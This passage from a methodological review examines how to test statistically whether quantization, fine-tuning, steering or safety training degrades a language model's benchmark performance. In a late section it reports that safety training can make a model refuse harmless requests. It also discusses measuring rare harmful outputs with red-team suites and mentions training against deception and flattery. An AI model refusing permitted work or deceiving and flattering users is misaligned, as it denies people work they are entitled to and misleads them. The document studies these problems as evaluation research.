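To test dropping items that are unlikely to flip, Kübler and colleagues used a version of MMLU-Pro in which the model writes out its answer. They ran the original 8B model ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counted how often it got each item right. They propose removing the items it always got right or always got wrong.

The remaining 6,807 of 12,032 items, which were unstable, contained 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit weights (86 percent) and 1,662 of the 1,864 caused by the FP8 cache (89 percent). A random set of the same size would have contained about 57 percent of each, so testing the unstable items finds over 50 percent more flips for the same number of answers.

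The published item counts are inconsistent. Kübler and colleagues write that they removed 5,604 items, which would leave 6,428, but they used 6,807 to calculate flip rates of 31.1 and 24.4 percent on the smaller set. With 6,428, the rates would be 32.9 and 25.9 percent. Either way, the smaller set is a little over half the benchmark, and the shares of flips retained stay the same if the flip counts are right.

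Choosing the items takes ten runs of the full benchmark, or about 120,000 answers. The smaller set then saves roughly 5,200 answers each time someone tests a new version, so it takes about 23 versions to make up for the initial runs. That may suit a team that compares many compression settings for one model, but not a developer with a single release to check.

The larger problem is that removing items can hide damage. If the original model always gets an item right, any flip will almost always be from right to wrong. Items it always gets wrong will almost always flip the other way. The FP8 cache flipped 202 of the removed items, and the 4-bit weights flipped 356, but the paper does not give the direction of these flips. The smaller set would have hidden losses of 1.7 and 3.0 points on the full benchmark if all of them were harmful, but no net loss if half were beneficial.

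So the smaller set would not, by itself, catch a change that breaks items the model always got right. If fine-tuning made a model forget a subject it knew well, and 150 reliably correct items became wrong, its MMLU-Pro score would fall by 1.2 points, but a test set without those items would show no change. A random subset would include some of them.

The risk is probably smaller for quantization. Rounding disturbs a model much as random noise does, so items that are unstable under noise are good candidates to flip. The set kept 86 to 89 percent of the flips, which supports this. But Kübler and colleagues tested it on only two compressed versions of the model they had used to choose the items. A different model would have its own unstable items, and a change that removes knowledge may not behave like noise.

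The discordance rate in this experiment also depended on the test format, even with the same model change and benchmark. The FP8 cache flipped 15.5 percent of MMLU-Pro items when the model had to write out its answers, compared with 7.2 percent in the standard version that Kübler and colleagues used in their main experiment. Ruling out a two-point loss would therefore take about 2,400 items in the written format and 1,120 in the standard one.

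### One compressed file or a whole method

Many quantization methods use a small sample of text, called calibration text, to decide how to round the weights, so a different sample produces a different compressed model. Singh examined how much the choice of sample matters for two widely used 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ.

Singh tested four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU (14,042 items) and GSM8K (1,000 items), which gave eight combinations of model and benchmark. For each of five random seeds, Singh drew 128 passages of web text and gave both methods the same passages. Each seed therefore produced a matched pair of compressed models, and any consistent advantage of one method should have appeared in all five pairs.

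In five of the eight combinations, the winner depended on the seed. The table shows GPTQ's accuracy minus AWQ's in those five, in points.

| Model and benchmark | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | −2.9 | −1.4 | +1.2 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
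| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | +2.1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.3 | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | +2.3 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −3.6 | −3.4 |

The two MMLU results are the strongest. With 14,042 items and about 18 percent discordance, the standard error of each difference is about 0.4 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ leads by 13 standard errors with seed 2, and GPTQ leads by five with seed 3. More test items would not have resolved the contradiction, because both results are almost certainly correct for the files Singh tested.

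On GSM8K the standard error is 1.3 to 1.4 points, so item-sampling error could have produced some of the reversals. For Llama-3.2-3B the reversal comes from a single seed, where AWQ got five more of the 1,000 items right. Singh acknowledges that the GSM8K results are poorly resolved. The five reversals did meet the threshold of three that Singh had set before running the experiment.

A claim that no degradation occurred can be about one file or about the method that produced it. A developer who releases a single compressed model only needs to show that this file is good enough, which testing it on enough items can do. Someone who writes that GPTQ lowers a model's score by less than two points is predicting how files that other people create with their own calibration text will perform. Across Singh's five seeds, the MMLU accuracy of the GPTQ files varied by 1.6 points for the most stable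 model and 6.4 points for the least stable. The accuracy of the AWQ files varied by 1.2 to 2.9 points.

For a claim about the method, the number of files tested limits the precision. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds and $S$ the number of seeds. However many items the benchmark has, the standard error of the method's average accuracy cannot fall below

$$\frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt S}$$

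For GPTQ on Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation on MMLU was 1.5 points. An estimate of the method's average score therefore has a standard error of about 1.5 points with one file and about 0.7 with five. A developer with only one file cannot estimate $\sigma_s$.

Averaging helped in Singh's data. When Singh resampled both seeds and items, the ranking of the five-seed averages held at least 95 percent of the time in six of the eight combinations. Singh does not conclude that five seeds are enough in general, and five observations give little information about how widely results might vary over many more calibration samples.

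### Differences that come from the test setup

An evaluation program has to find the final answer in a model's text before it can mark it. Singh ran an unquantized Qwen2.5-1.5B model on 1,000 GSM8K items and scored the same responses with two filters supplied with the benchmark. Accuracy was 23.2 percent with the strict filter and 56.6 percent with the flexible one. The strict filter rejected 617 responses because the model put a dollar sign in front of its final number. A separate scoring program marked 336 of those as correct.

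Singh then changed one setting at a time on 200 of the items, keeping the model the same. Switching from the flexible filter to the strict one flipped 45.5 percent of the items, all from right to wrong. On the same items, 4-bit quantization flipped 28.7 percent on average. Turning off the chat template, the formatting that marks which parts of the text are the user's, flipped 32 percent and lowered the score by ten points. On 400 MMLU items, turning it off flipped 21 percent and raised the score by 4.5 points. These are exploratory results from one small model, so the figures may not carry over to others, but any test that extracts an answer from free text can have this problem.

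A developer who compares a new score with one published earlier can easily end up comparing results from different filters. Suppose the original model's published accuracy is 56.6 percent with the flexible filter, and the developer scores the quantized version with the strict one. Accuracy will appear to fall by about 33 points even if every response is identical. If the filters are reversed, the developer could miss a very large loss.

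Using the same filter for both models solves this, but the choice of filter still affects what the test measures. If quantization makes a model write a dollar sign more often, its score will drop under a strict filter but not under a flexible one. A person reading the answer would probably not care, but a program that expects a bare number would fail. The developer has to decide whether such formatting changes matter before looking at the scores.

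Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) may have had a mismatch of this kind in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. They quantized four models at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ARC, a science benchmark, fell from 81.1 percent to 64.2 at 8 bits and then stayed flat, with 64.6 percent at 3 bits. If rounding to 8 bits had lowered accuracy by 17 points, rounding to 3 bits should have lowered it more. Another model, Vicuna-7B, gained 11 points on HellaSwag at 8 bits.

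The flips look odd too. On WinoGrande, the 8-bit Vicuna model and its original disagreed on 46 percent of the items, almost as often as two models guessing independently between two options. Kübler and colleagues found 4.5 percent discordance when they stored only the weights of their 8B model in 8 bits. A difference in how Rababah and colleagues ran or scored the original and quantized models would explain all of these results. Running an unquantized copy through the same program as the 8-bit version would test this.

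The right baseline for any before-and-after test is a fresh run of the old model under the new model's settings. Without it, a developer cannot attribute a loss to quantization, because differences in prompts, scoring or software could also have caused it. It is also hard to know whether a few flips are unusual without a second run of the old model, which shows how much noise remains.

### What flips are evidence of

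Dutta and colleagues treat flips as damage in themselves, even when the score is unchanged. Kübler and colleagues object that plain reruns flip items too, so there is no natural number of flips that a harmless change should produce. They add that accuracy does have a natural standard, since a harmless change should cause equal numbers of harmful and beneficial flips on average.

They also object to treating a loss of up to two points as negligible. With enough items, they could show that much smaller losses were real. They think accuracy seemed unable to detect damage partly because researchers compared totals and ignored sampling error.

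Kübler and colleagues took a discordance rate of 5 percent from Dutta and colleagues' paper and tested it on their own data as a threshold for degradation. This rule would reject the 8B model with FP8 weights, which flipped 8.7 percent of items but had no measurable loss. It would accept the 70B model in 8-bit integers, which flipped only 4.2 percent but lost 0.61 points. Dutta and colleagues had described the threshold loosely and had not proposed a formal test, so its failure is stronger evidence against fixed cutoffs than against reporting flips.

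The argument from reruns is also weaker on some benchmarks than on others. On MATH, a plain rerun flipped 6.6 percent of the items and the FP8 cache flipped 15.9 percent, so a good part of the cache's flips could be noise. On MMLU-Pro, the plain rerun flipped no items and the hardware changes flipped at most 1.5 percent, while the FP8 weights flipped 7.1 percent, so rounding the weights clearly changed the model's behavior. It also corrected slightly more answers than it broke, 443 against 407.

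Rababah and colleagues side with Dutta and colleagues. They measure Correctness Agreement, the share of items that both models get right. Their highest value was 68.2 percent, from which they infer that 31.8 percent of the decisions flipped. But that remainder includes every item that both models got wrong. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and Correctness Agreement $A$, the discordance rate is

$$d=p_1+p_2-2A$$

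In this case the accuracies were 80.8 and 71.0 percent, so the discordance rate was 15.4 percent, about half the figure they give. Some of that discordance may come from the suspected mismatch between test setups. These measurements are poor evidence of how much quantization changes a model, but their general point, that equal scores can hide many flips, follows from arithmetic alone.

Helcig and colleagues avoid the choice between accuracy and flips by defining two standards. A quantized model is "task-lossless" if it keeps at least 99 percent of the original's benchmark scores on average. It is "distribution-lossless" if its probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) are almost the same as the original's. They measure the second property by the expected acceptance rate:

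$$\text{EAR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k\min\bigl(p_i(k),q_i(k)\bigr)$$

Here $p_i(k)$ and $q_i(k)$ are the probabilities that the original and quantized models give to token $k$ at position $i$ in a text sample with $N$ positions. If the original model gives two tokens 70 and 30 percent and the quantized model gives them 60 and 40, the overlap is 60 plus 30, or 90 percent. Helcig and colleagues generally require an average overlap of at least 99 percent.

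Their method met the first standard with 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight, depending on the model, and needed 5.0 to 6.6 bits for the second. They call benchmarks "a blunt instrument" for telling compressed versions apart, and their results support this. A more heavily compressed version of Qwen3-8B scored higher on average than the one built to the stricter standard, with 100.3 percent of the original's score against 99.3 percent.

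Because the first standard uses an average, it can also miss a loss on one benchmark. A compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B passed with 99.1 percent overall, although its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 70.8 to 68.3. A developer who allowed a drop of at most two points on each benchmark would have to reject it.

The stricter standard does not guarantee identical answers either. If two models agree on each token 99 percent of the time and their disagreements are independent, they will produce the same 100-token answer about 37 percent of the time. Most of the differences may not matter. Helcig and colleagues fed one model's responses to 15 prompts through its quantized copy and found that the two models had the same top choice for 98.1 percent of the tokens. The remaining differences were in punctuation or wording, with no factual errors.

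Users would notice one difference, a higher cost from longer reasoning. On GSM8K, the task-lossless version of Qwen3-8B used 2.2 percent more reasoning tokens than the original, while the stricter version used no more. Accuracy tests would not have revealed this increase, because the task-lossless version's answers were about as accurate as the original's.

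## Experiments with fine-tuning and safety training

Quantization is meant to preserve a model's behavior, while fine-tuning, safety training, unlearning and activation steering are meant to change it. Unlearning trains a model to forget chosen material, and activation steering alters the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. These four methods affect some abilities more than others, so they can damage performance on one skill, one language or one kind of request while leaving the rest of the model's behavior mostly unchanged.

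*Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.6 percent on HellaSwag, up from 45.2, but 3.7 percent on GSM8K, down from 33.5. Both results are precise, and even without pairing, the HellaSwag standard errors rule out a loss of more than about 0.8 points. If a developer had declared a one-point margin and run all 10,042 HellaSwag items, the model would have passed a non-inferiority test despite losing about nine-tenths of its GSM8K score.

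Math scores also fell most in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which covers eight language models retrained to model human cognition. On metabench, the 858-item reduction of six benchmarks, GSM8K scores fell significantly in six of the eight models, by 25 points in the smallest and 12 in one with 14 billion parameters. A small subset can detect damage of this size if it has enough items on the damaged skill and the developer scores that skill separately. A 12-point loss on one benchmark lowers the average of all six by only two points.

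Steering results suggest that the language of the test items also matters. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 ways of making two Gemma models express a chosen concept, including prompting and fine-tuning. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often persisted, but fluency and relevance to the request tended to decline more than in English, so a check on English items alone would have understated the damage.

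Showing that a method preserves capabilities in one use also doesn't show that it will in another. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one steering method largely preserved the capabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when the target was compassion. When the target was honesty, the same method lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points because it also strongly steered the model on ordinary inputs that needed no correction. A different method stayed within about three points of the unsteered model for both targets.

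### How a broad subset dilutes a concentrated loss

Suppose fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 20 points on a skill that makes up 5 percent of a benchmark and leaves average accuracy on the other items unchanged. The total score falls by $0.05\times20=1$ point. A random 100-item subset contains five items that test the skill on average, but two or fewer about one time in eight. If fine-tuning turns a fifth of the skill's answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the subset will include one newly wrong answer on average and none 37 percent of the time.

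The test also has to distinguish that single item from the other flips. At 10 percent discordance, the standard error on 100 items is 3.2 points, so a test on the total score would detect the one-point drop only about 9 percent of the time. Detecting it with 80 percent power takes about 6,200 random items. If the developer tests the damaged skill separately, the loss is 20 points again and about 40 items are enough even if a quarter of them flip, but it is difficult to know which skill to test.

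Gains elsewhere can cancel even the one-point drop. If the same fine-tuning improves another skill by five points, and that skill makes up 20 percent of the benchmark, the total does not change. Testing on more items would then only give a more precise estimate of the unchanged total.

Taking a few questions from every subject does not solve the problem. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) describes a check that uses the first five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 285 in all. This covers every subject, but a 20-point drop in a subject's score is a difference of only one question.

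### What 100 questions can catch

In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models to plan with a fixed set of industrial software tools. They then tested the models for forgetting with 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Gemma 4 E4B fell from 84 correct answers to 67. It missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly, and correctly answered four it had previously missed.

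This loss is real, with a paired 95 percent interval of about 8 to 26 points and an exact one-sided McNemar p-value of 0.0005. The discordance rate was 25 percent, well above the 10 percent assumed so far. One heavily fine-tuned model does not establish a typical rate, but it is a reason to try higher values when planning a fine-tuning test.

The other model, Qwen3-4B, dropped from 75 to 46. Shemla and colleagues report especially severe losses in some subjects, with logic falling from 75 to 25 percent and marketing from 88 to 38. Each of those subjects had only eight questions, so each drop amounts to four answers. Even if only four answers changed in a subject, all from right to wrong, the one-sided p-value would be 1/16. The 100 questions therefore clearly show that Qwen3-4B got worse overall, but they are weak evidence about which subjects it got worse in.

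Shemla and colleagues also compared two sizes of adapter (the small set of extra weights that this kind of fine-tuning trains). Gemma scored 69 with the smaller adapter and 67 with the larger. They interpret this as a trade-off between learning the tools and keeping general knowledge, and suggest using the smaller adapter where general reasoning matters. The trade-off is plausible, but a gap of two questions is little evidence for it, because the original Gemma model's score changed by three questions when they only switched it from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

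### Claims of preserved capability

In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models to respond to harmful requests with harmless information on a related topic, then tested them on the 100-item tinyBenchmarks versions of MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and HellaSwag. They conclude that the training "does not result in a degradation of performance" on general language tasks, but they do not state how large a drop would count as degradation.

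On the MMLU subset, the estimated scores fell from 48 to 46 percent for Llama 2, from 63 to 62 for Llama 3.2 and from 62 to 61 for Mistral. The paper reports each score with an error of ±0.00, which a reader could easily mistake for near-perfect precision. That figure is the standard deviation over three runs on the same 100 items, so it doesn't include the error from sampling those items.

To find the loss that such data leave open, take the measured loss $L$ and add the usual one-sided allowance:

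$$L+1.645\sqrt{\frac{d-L^2}{n}}$$

The table applies this to several published results, using the earlier discordance rate of 10 percent and the 25 percent that Shemla and colleagues observed. For Rachidy and colleagues' results, it treats the anchor items as an equally weighted random sample, which is only an approximation because the scores come from an IRT model. The second row averages three of their four subsets, excluding TruthfulQA, where Mistral's score rose by six points.

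| Result | Items | Measured loss (points) | Loss not excluded, 10% discordance | Loss not excluded, 25% discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachidy and colleagues, MMLU subset, Llama 2 | 100 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| Rachidy and colleagues, three subsets, Mistral | 300 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping*, HumanEval | 164 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 10.1 |

Rachidy and colleagues' models may well have lost almost nothing, but their measurements are also compatible with a seven-point loss on MMLU, which most users would care about.

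The published figures in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* set tighter limits on the possible loss for larger benchmarks. On MMLU, the score rose slightly and the implied standard error is about 0.6 points, which rules out a loss of more than about 0.6 points. On the programming set MBPP, losses of up to 5.8 points remain possible. Both versions of the model had already gone through unlearning, so none of these figures measures any loss caused by unlearning itself.

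A subset causes fewer problems when the final claim does not depend on it. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used a 100-item MMLU subset only to search for training settings, and reported its final results on the full MMLU. The search may still have picked a setting that scored well on the 100 items by chance, but using the full benchmark would largely remove that error from the reported score.

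These are individual papers, and they don't show how common such claims are among people who fine-tune models.

### A check that passed a 12-point drop

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents to invent and test training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. Every method also had to pass a capability check on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval items. A method failed if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the original model's.

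The best method for each of the ten misbehaviors passed the capability check. Yet IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and one method lost 10 points on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues explain that the intervals separate only when a drop exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points. They write that their check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

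The check is this lenient partly because it compares two separate intervals, which don't separate until the difference reaches about 2.8 standard errors. An ordinary two-sided test needs only 1.96. The check also ignores pairing, although both models answered the same items. If exactly one of the two models was correct on a quarter of the 200 IFEval items, the paired 95 percent interval for a ten-point drop would run from about 3 to 17 points. A paired test would find drops of this size significant as long as that share was below about 48 percent, so the data behind the five largest drops almost certainly contained good evidence of a loss.

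IFEval scores fell in all ten runs, across different training methods, which also suggests that training caused the drops. If training had no effect on IFEval, ten drops out of ten would be as likely as ten coin tosses all landing tails, about one in a thousand. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the ten runs shared test items and several shared an original model.

The check is still useful for its purpose despite these limits. Chen and colleagues needed a test that ran in minutes on one GPU and discarded ruined models, because the agents submitted well over a thousand methods. But it would be a mistake to cite a pass as evidence that the training caused no degradation.

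### Thresholds that are not margins

A threshold set in advance helps only if the developer uses it in the right test. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets that can make a model misbehave well outside the subject of its training. To distinguish misbehavior from lost competence, they ran 500 ARC questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval items before and after fine-tuning. They flagged a result as doubtful if the average capability score fell by more than five points while misbehavior rose.

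Their five-point threshold applies to the measured loss, which will fall below five about half the time if the true average loss is exactly five. At 25 percent discordance, the average of the three benchmarks has a standard error of about 1.8 points for a single fine-tuned model. The measured loss would therefore have to be under two points to show that the true loss was under five.

Averaging also shrinks a loss confined to one of the three benchmarks. Such a loss has to exceed 15 points before the average drops by more than five. A 14-point loss on GSM8K alone, for example, would lower the average by only 4.7 points. Domingues and colleagues report the three benchmarks separately, so a careful reader can still find a loss on any one of them.

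A second language model also judged whether each response to free-form prompts was coherent. Averaged over the 13 datasets, Qwen3-8B's capability score rose by one point, while the share of its responses judged coherent fell by 26.5 points. The multiple-choice questions and math problems did not reveal this drop.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses wording that fits this kind of evidence. Scores on most of its eight benchmarks fell within a narrow band across all the training methods and baselines it compared, and the paper concludes only that "catastrophic degradations" are not an obvious explanation for its main results.

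### A preregistered equivalence test

In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) trained a small adapter to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's confidence more informative on science questions. The publicly preregistered plan included a test of whether this would harm the model in history, arts or geography. Cacioli fixed a margin before training and then ran an equivalence test.

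The measure was meta-d′, which describes how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, with higher values being better. Cacioli set the margin at 0.17 in either direction and used TOST with 90 percent intervals. All three subjects failed this equivalence test.

| Subject | Questions | Change in meta-d′ | 90% interval | TOST result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 956 | +0.323 | −0.053 to +0.543 | Not equivalent |
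| Arts | 847 | −0.273 | −0.498 to +0.121 | Not equivalent |
| Geography | 581 | +0.059 | −0.470 to +0.324 | Not equivalent |

Cacioli correctly treats these failures as a sign of imprecise measurement, not as evidence that the training did harm. No result could have passed with intervals this wide, because the narrowest spans 0.60 and the range from −0.17 to +0.17 spans only 0.34. If the intervals shrink with the square root of the number of questions, an unchanged model would need roughly 9,000 to 10,000 questions per subject to pass 80 percent of the time. A power calculation beforehand, using a rough guess at the noise in meta-d′, would have shown that the test had too few questions.

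The choice of a two-sided test also mattered. Cacioli called the hypothesis "non-degradation", which only concerns losses, but history failed because it might have improved by more than the margin. The lower end of its interval is −0.053, inside the margin, so it would have passed a non-inferiority test with the same data.

Over all 3,000 questions, including science, accuracy fell from 67.6 to 65.8 percent. Cacioli did not set an accuracy margin. With a two-point margin, the adapter would have failed a non-inferiority test, since at 25 percent discordance the data are consistent with a loss of up to 3.3 points. Cacioli's claim was properly designed, but it concerned only one property of the model and would not have covered accuracy even if it had succeeded.

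### When harmful answers are rare

Safety training creates a different statistical problem because unsafe answers can be rare. A developer who fine-tunes a model for customer service may want to show that it has not become more likely to help with dangerous requests. If the original model gives an unsafe answer to one prompt in a hundred, a few hundred prompts will produce only a handful of unsafe answers to compare.

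Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used eight widely used test suites to simulate comparisons between a model with an unsafe rate of 1 percent and one with a rate of 0.5 percent. The chance of detecting the improvement, or statistical power, ranged from 14.9 to 59.3 percent. It was 22.6 percent for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 18.7 percent for HarmBench, which has 400. Reaching 80 percent power requires about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test or 4,670 with a two-sided test. Detecting a deterioration from 0.5 to 1 percent requires the same number.

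The two ends of that range come from suites that don't measure harmful answers. XSTest, at the bottom, uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, at the top, is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things and notes that only the size of each suite enters the calculation. The 1 percent rate is also an assumption, and at 8 percent, half of the suites had adequate power.

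Putting an upper limit on one model's unsafe response rate is easier than comparing two models. The calculation is the same as for a subset with no flips. Finding no unsafe responses on 299 independent prompts excludes an unsafe rate of 1 percent or more, and finding none on AdvBench's 520 lowers the limit to 0.57 percent. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether, and the argument is sound for harms this common. To exclude a rate of 0.1 percent, a developer needs 2,995 prompts without a failure.

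An upper limit on the failure rate may be enough for a release decision, but it does not show that nothing got worse. If the rate rose fortyfold, from 0.01 percent in the original model to 0.4 percent in the new one, a test of 299 prompts would probably still find no failures in the original and quite possibly none in either. A model under the limit can also fail the test by chance. With a true rate of 0.5 percent, half of what the test is meant to exclude, a model gets through 299 prompts without a failure only 22 percent of the time.

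Kaur treats the two models' results as independent when calculating how many prompts a comparison needs. Developers normally give both models the same prompts, so they can pair the results and may need fewer prompts, depending on how much the unsafe answers overlap. In the earlier example, the unsafe rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent. If the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also failed, the results differ on 0.5 percent of prompts, and the normal approximation gives a count of about 1,230. If half of the new model's failures are on prompts that the old one handled safely, the results differ on 1 percent and the count is about 2,470. If the failures are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the count from 3,679.

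Even in the best case, pairing helps little with the existing suites. The exact McNemar test needs at least five flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5 percent level. AdvBench would produce 2.6 flips on average. An 80 percent chance of at least five flips requires about 1,340 prompts.

Real suites also contain many prompts built from the same template, so they need the same correction as related benchmark items. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the correction would raise the required number of prompts from 3,679 to about 7,000. Repeated responses to one prompt raise the same issue. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that can produce harmful output. The card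 doesn't give enough information to calculate the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would pass any test for harmful answers. Safety training can make a model refuse some harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a stalled computer process. Users then lose a capability, even if the model's knowledge is intact.

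Ordinary capability subsets are poorly suited to finding this loss. Chen and colleagues scored each MMLU question by checking which of the four answer letters the model assigned the highest probability, so the model had no opportunity to refuse. GSM8K lets a model write freely, but school math problems seldom resemble dangerous requests. In later experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues added a separate check for refusals of harmless queries and rejected methods that increased them. Yang and colleagues also count false refusals among the side effects of steering.

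This loss is easier to measure than a rise in harmful answers, because testers can choose prompts near the boundary, where refusals are fairly common. If 5 percent of XSTest's 250 safe prompts flip between an answer and a refusal, and the total number of refusals stays the same, the data rule out a rise of more than about 2.3 points. At that flip rate, ruling out a two-point rise with 80 percent power takes about 773 safe prompts. The result would apply to safe prompts that sound dangerous, and the refusal rate on everyday requests is probably much lower.

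## Published claims and deployed services: what the record shows

Most people who read a no-degradation claim cannot repeat the test behind it. They see a sentence in a release note, or they use a hosted model and assume it works as well as it did last month. Singh examined the public evidence on compressed models by collecting item-by-item results and then auditing the claims. For hosted models, the evidence comes from providers' accounts of faults and from outsiders who keep testing the services.

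### What published results can settle

Of Singh's 1,707 pairings, 1,398 come from an archive of the first Open LLM Leaderboard and cover models from around 2023 that volunteers compressed. The other 309 cover newer versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Neural Magic, now part of the software company Red Hat, compressed and tested these itself. Singh compared two models only on items with identical prompts.

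Over all the pairings, the median discordance rate was 12 percent and the median net difference, ignoring its direction, was 2.2 points.

| | Older volunteer models | Newer vendor models |
|---|---|---|
| Median discordance rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net difference, ignoring direction | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within two points (TOST) | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significant difference (McNemar) | 26.5% | 6.1% |
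| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

For most pairings, the data could neither establish equivalence nor show a difference. Many pairings cover one small task, such as a single MMLU subject. With 198 items and the older models' median discordance rate, the standard error is 2.6 points. A compressed model could tie with its original and still fail the equivalence test. Its score would have to change by about five points for the difference to be significant. To pass the equivalence test, a tied model would need about 930 items at the older models' discordance rate, or 325 at the newer models' rate.

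The newer models had 19 significant differences in 309 pairings. Chance could account for up to 15 of them, although the exact McNemar test usually produces fewer false positives than that. The counts also imply that 11 of the 1,707 pairings both passed the equivalence test and differed significantly, as happened with the English and Korean puzzles in *NOLLI*.

The median of 2.2 points is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy usually lost to compression, because two equally accurate models tested on 100 items with 12 percent discordance would differ by more than about 2.3 points half the time. Singh notes that the median discordance was about 5.2 times the median net difference in both sources, and infers that flips cancel out as thoroughly under newer methods as under older ones. But this ratio also depends on the number of items. Testing more items reduces the sampling error in the net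 difference without changing the discordance rate, so the match may be a coincidence.

Discordance varied a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSR | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| BIG-bench Hard | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| HellaSwag | 3.1% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| GPQA | 3.5% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K | 4.0% | 7.7% | 19.8% |
| WinoGrande | 6.7% | 9.2% | 22.1% |
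| MMLU | 9.3% | 14.0% | 25.9% |
| MATH | 10.7% | 14.1% | 16.9% |
| All pairings | 6.4% | 12.0% | 22.5% |

Singh uses these rates to calculate how many items each benchmark needs, and observes that a hard benchmark does not necessarily produce many flips. Models scored lower on GPQA than on MMLU, but their answers flipped only about a third as often. Part of this difference is probably because different models were compared on each benchmark. The older leaderboard did not include GPQA, so the GPQA rate reflects only the newer and gentler compression, while most of the MMLU pairings come from the older models.

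How the record came about limits all of these figures. An older pairing exists only if somebody submitted both the original and the compressed model to the leaderboard, and the newer pairings come from a single vendor that tested its own releases. Versions that performed badly may never have been published. Each pair of models also contributes many pairings, so the 1,707 are far from independent. Singh presents the figures as a description of the public record, and they cannot give the probability that a newly compressed model is equivalent to its original.

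### An audit of 16 claims

Singh then looked for claims of equivalence in papers that introduce compression methods, official model cards, and documentation for software that runs models. A source qualified if a sentence or table caption described the compressed model's benchmark quality as equal or nearly equal to the original's. Singh found 17 claims but later dropped one because the recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

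None of the remaining 16 came with a margin set in advance. Ten used only words, such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was always a result measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept, so it couldn't be the standard for judging that result.

No source released item-by-item results for the tasks its claim covered, although three released them for other tasks. Singh considers this the more serious omission, because without them a reader cannot run a paired test at any sample size or even count the flips. For a benchmark with a few thousand items, these results would take up a few megabytes.

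Singh probably undercounts such claims. Six model cards from one publisher offered the same kind of evidence, but only three stated the conclusion in a sentence. The other three just presented the scores, two side by side and one in a table, and a reader would draw the same conclusion from them.

The audit found much less fault with the size of the evaluations. For 11 of the 16 claims, Singh calculated how many items a two-point margin would require. No source reported its discordance rate, so Singh used the median from similar pairings in the survey. The other five claims did not allow this calculation, four because the source omitted essential information, such as the sample size or the original model's score, and one because it concerned image captions with graded scores.

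Ten of the 11 evaluations had enough items, and they still did when Singh assumed the upper-quartile discordance rate instead. The exception, in the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010. That requirement assumes a discordance rate of 13.0 percent. At rates below 11.9 percent, which 44 percent of the comparable pairings have, 1,838 items would be enough. Singh found no claim to be false and thinks several are very probably correct.

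This is good evidence that publishers of compressed models do not generally test too little to support their claims. It is consistent with the survey because the survey counted small tasks separately, whereas the audit judged each claim as a whole. Having enough items does not guarantee passing the test, which outsiders cannot run without the item-by-item results.

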